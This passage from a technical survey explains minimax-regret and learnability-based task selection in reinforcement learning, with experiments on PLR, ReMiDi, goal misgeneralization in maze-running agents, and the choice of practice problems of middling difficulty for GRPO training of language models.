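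One experiment compared PLR and ReMiDi on a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Some levels show the answer and others hide it, and the hidden levels have ten times the reward and penalty. Guessing on a hidden level gives an expected regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. Even with exact regrets, PLR trained almost entirely on hidden levels and failed on the visible ones. ReMiDi did as well on hidden levels and chose correctly on every visible one. PLR was therefore "overly conservative" by the second test, because its failure on visible levels brought no gain on hidden ones.

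The same thing happened with simulated robots, which could practise walking or face levels where they had to guess an arbitrary action. The table shows average walking returns across ten runs.

| Training | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst raw return | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| Worst regret (PLR) | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Regret was no better than raw return in these tests, but Beukman and colleagues designed them to contain unavoidable regret, which they say had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks.

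### Rare levels that expose the wrong goal

Ignoring how rare a situation is can also be an advantage. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it nearly always coincides with the right one in training. In the main example, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner of a maze. A mouse that runs to the corner does almost as well in training as one that seeks the cheese, but fails later if the cheese is elsewhere.

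Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. Ignoring the cheese then lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if average-case training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, it may produce a policy that ignores the cheese. Minimax regret training prevents this, because the adversary can choose nothing but mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. If training gets within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret, the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible under any mix of mazes.

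The guarantee is this strong because the mouse can see the whole maze. One policy can be best in every maze, so the mouse can do well in rare mazes without doing worse in common ones. If training used worst-case return instead of worst-case regret, the mouse could still end up pursuing the wrong goal when some mazes give every policy a low return.

In the experiments, the share of levels that separate the two goals ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, agents given average-case training learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1 per cent. The best combination, ACCEL with exact regrets, was highly robust at every share tested, in all three environments. But these methods work only if the trainer can generate the rare levels and reward the agent correctly in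 them.

### Tasks solved half the time

Exact regret is rarely available, and the usual estimates can be poor. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them on a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles. One estimate subtracts the return the agent expects on a level from the highest return it has achieved there so far. The other measures how often, and by how much, the agent does better than it expected. Across 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, the first estimate rose slightly with the success rate, whereas true regret falls as the agent succeeds more often. The second varied so much that it also gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered.

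Rutherford and colleagues therefore dropped regret and scored each level by its "learnability", $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This score is zero if the agent always or never succeeds and highest at $p=0.5$. It can be read as the chance of a success to learn from, $p$, times the room for improvement, $1-p$. Their method samples random levels, runs the agent on each several times, and trains partly on those with the highest scores.

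The researchers judged agents by their success on the worst few per cent of 10,000 solvable levels, and ran each agent again on those levels so that bad luck in the first attempts didn't count against it. Agents trained using learnability did better on these levels than agents trained with existing methods, although average success was similar for all methods. Exact regret worked about as well as learnability, but only when they removed unsolvable levels first.

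Many developers now choose practice problems for language models in the same way. GRPO compares a model's attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. The table shows how often this happens with eight independent attempts.

| Success rate | $p(1-p)$ | Chance that all eight attempts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 66% |
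| 20% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |

*RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on 200 programming problems, and 74 per cent of the groups of attempts gave no signal.

The preference for tasks of middling difficulty predates language-model training. *Prompt replay* (2026) builds on earlier work to derive a target success rate of 50 per cent. For a small training step, the expected improvement is roughly proportional to the squared size of the gradient, which grows with the variance of the reward. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability $p$, that variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing signal with noise, and *Learning on the Job* (2025) also recommends questions that the model solves half the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026)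 cautions that such arguments are not proofs, relies instead on tests of different target rates, and treats 50 per cent as a default that noisy rewards can shift.

The derivation covers only the next step of training, not the final result. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives harder problems more weight than GRPO does. In its tests on mazes and school mathematics, the trained model solved a larger share of the problems at least once.

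A success rate near one half can also mislead. An agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time however long it trains, and so does a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions. Learnability scores these cases highest, although there may be nothing to learn. A solvable task that the learner has never solved scores zero, so the rule offers no protection on the tasks where the learner is worst.

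### Estimating the best achievable loss

Every method based on regret needs the best achievable loss or return, and an error in that number changes what the learner does. Suppose the trainer in the 100-task example estimates the odd task's noise as $b$ when it is really $c$. Minimising the largest estimated regret then gives

$$w=\frac{1+c-b}{2},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 0.3 and the trainer assumes no noise, the learner outputs 0.65, the same as with raw loss. If the trainer estimates 0.8, it outputs 0.25. An estimate of 1.3 or more makes it ignore the odd task completely.

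In reinforcement learning, the trainer often treats the agent's highest return so far on a level as the best achievable. This hides the level's regret until the agent happens to do well on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran into this in an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The levels that exposed the wrong goal had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance. Using this estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than average-case training, but it did well when a graph algorithm computed each level's exact regret. PAIRED has a similar weakness, because a maze that the antagonist hasn't learned to solve looks the same as an impossible one.

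Mead and colleagues estimate the best return from the agent's own predictions instead. If the agent reaches a point from which it expects a high return and then gets a low one, the difference counts as regret. This method can identify a hard level even if the agent has never succeeded on it. They report that it outperformed earlier estimates, including in mazes where the agent must find a key before it can open a door. However, an agent that overestimates its return will also give impossible levels a high score. They therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, which excludes impossible levels but also those that are too hard for now.

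A mathematics problem with a written solution is easier to classify, because the trainer knows that a correct answer exists. *GHPO* (2025) uses written solutions to help with problems that a model keeps failing. In its worked example, it added the first half of the solution to the question, and the model then produced at least one correct answer to learn from. This doesn't show that the model can learn to solve the problem without that help, so the best loss it could achieve remains unknown.
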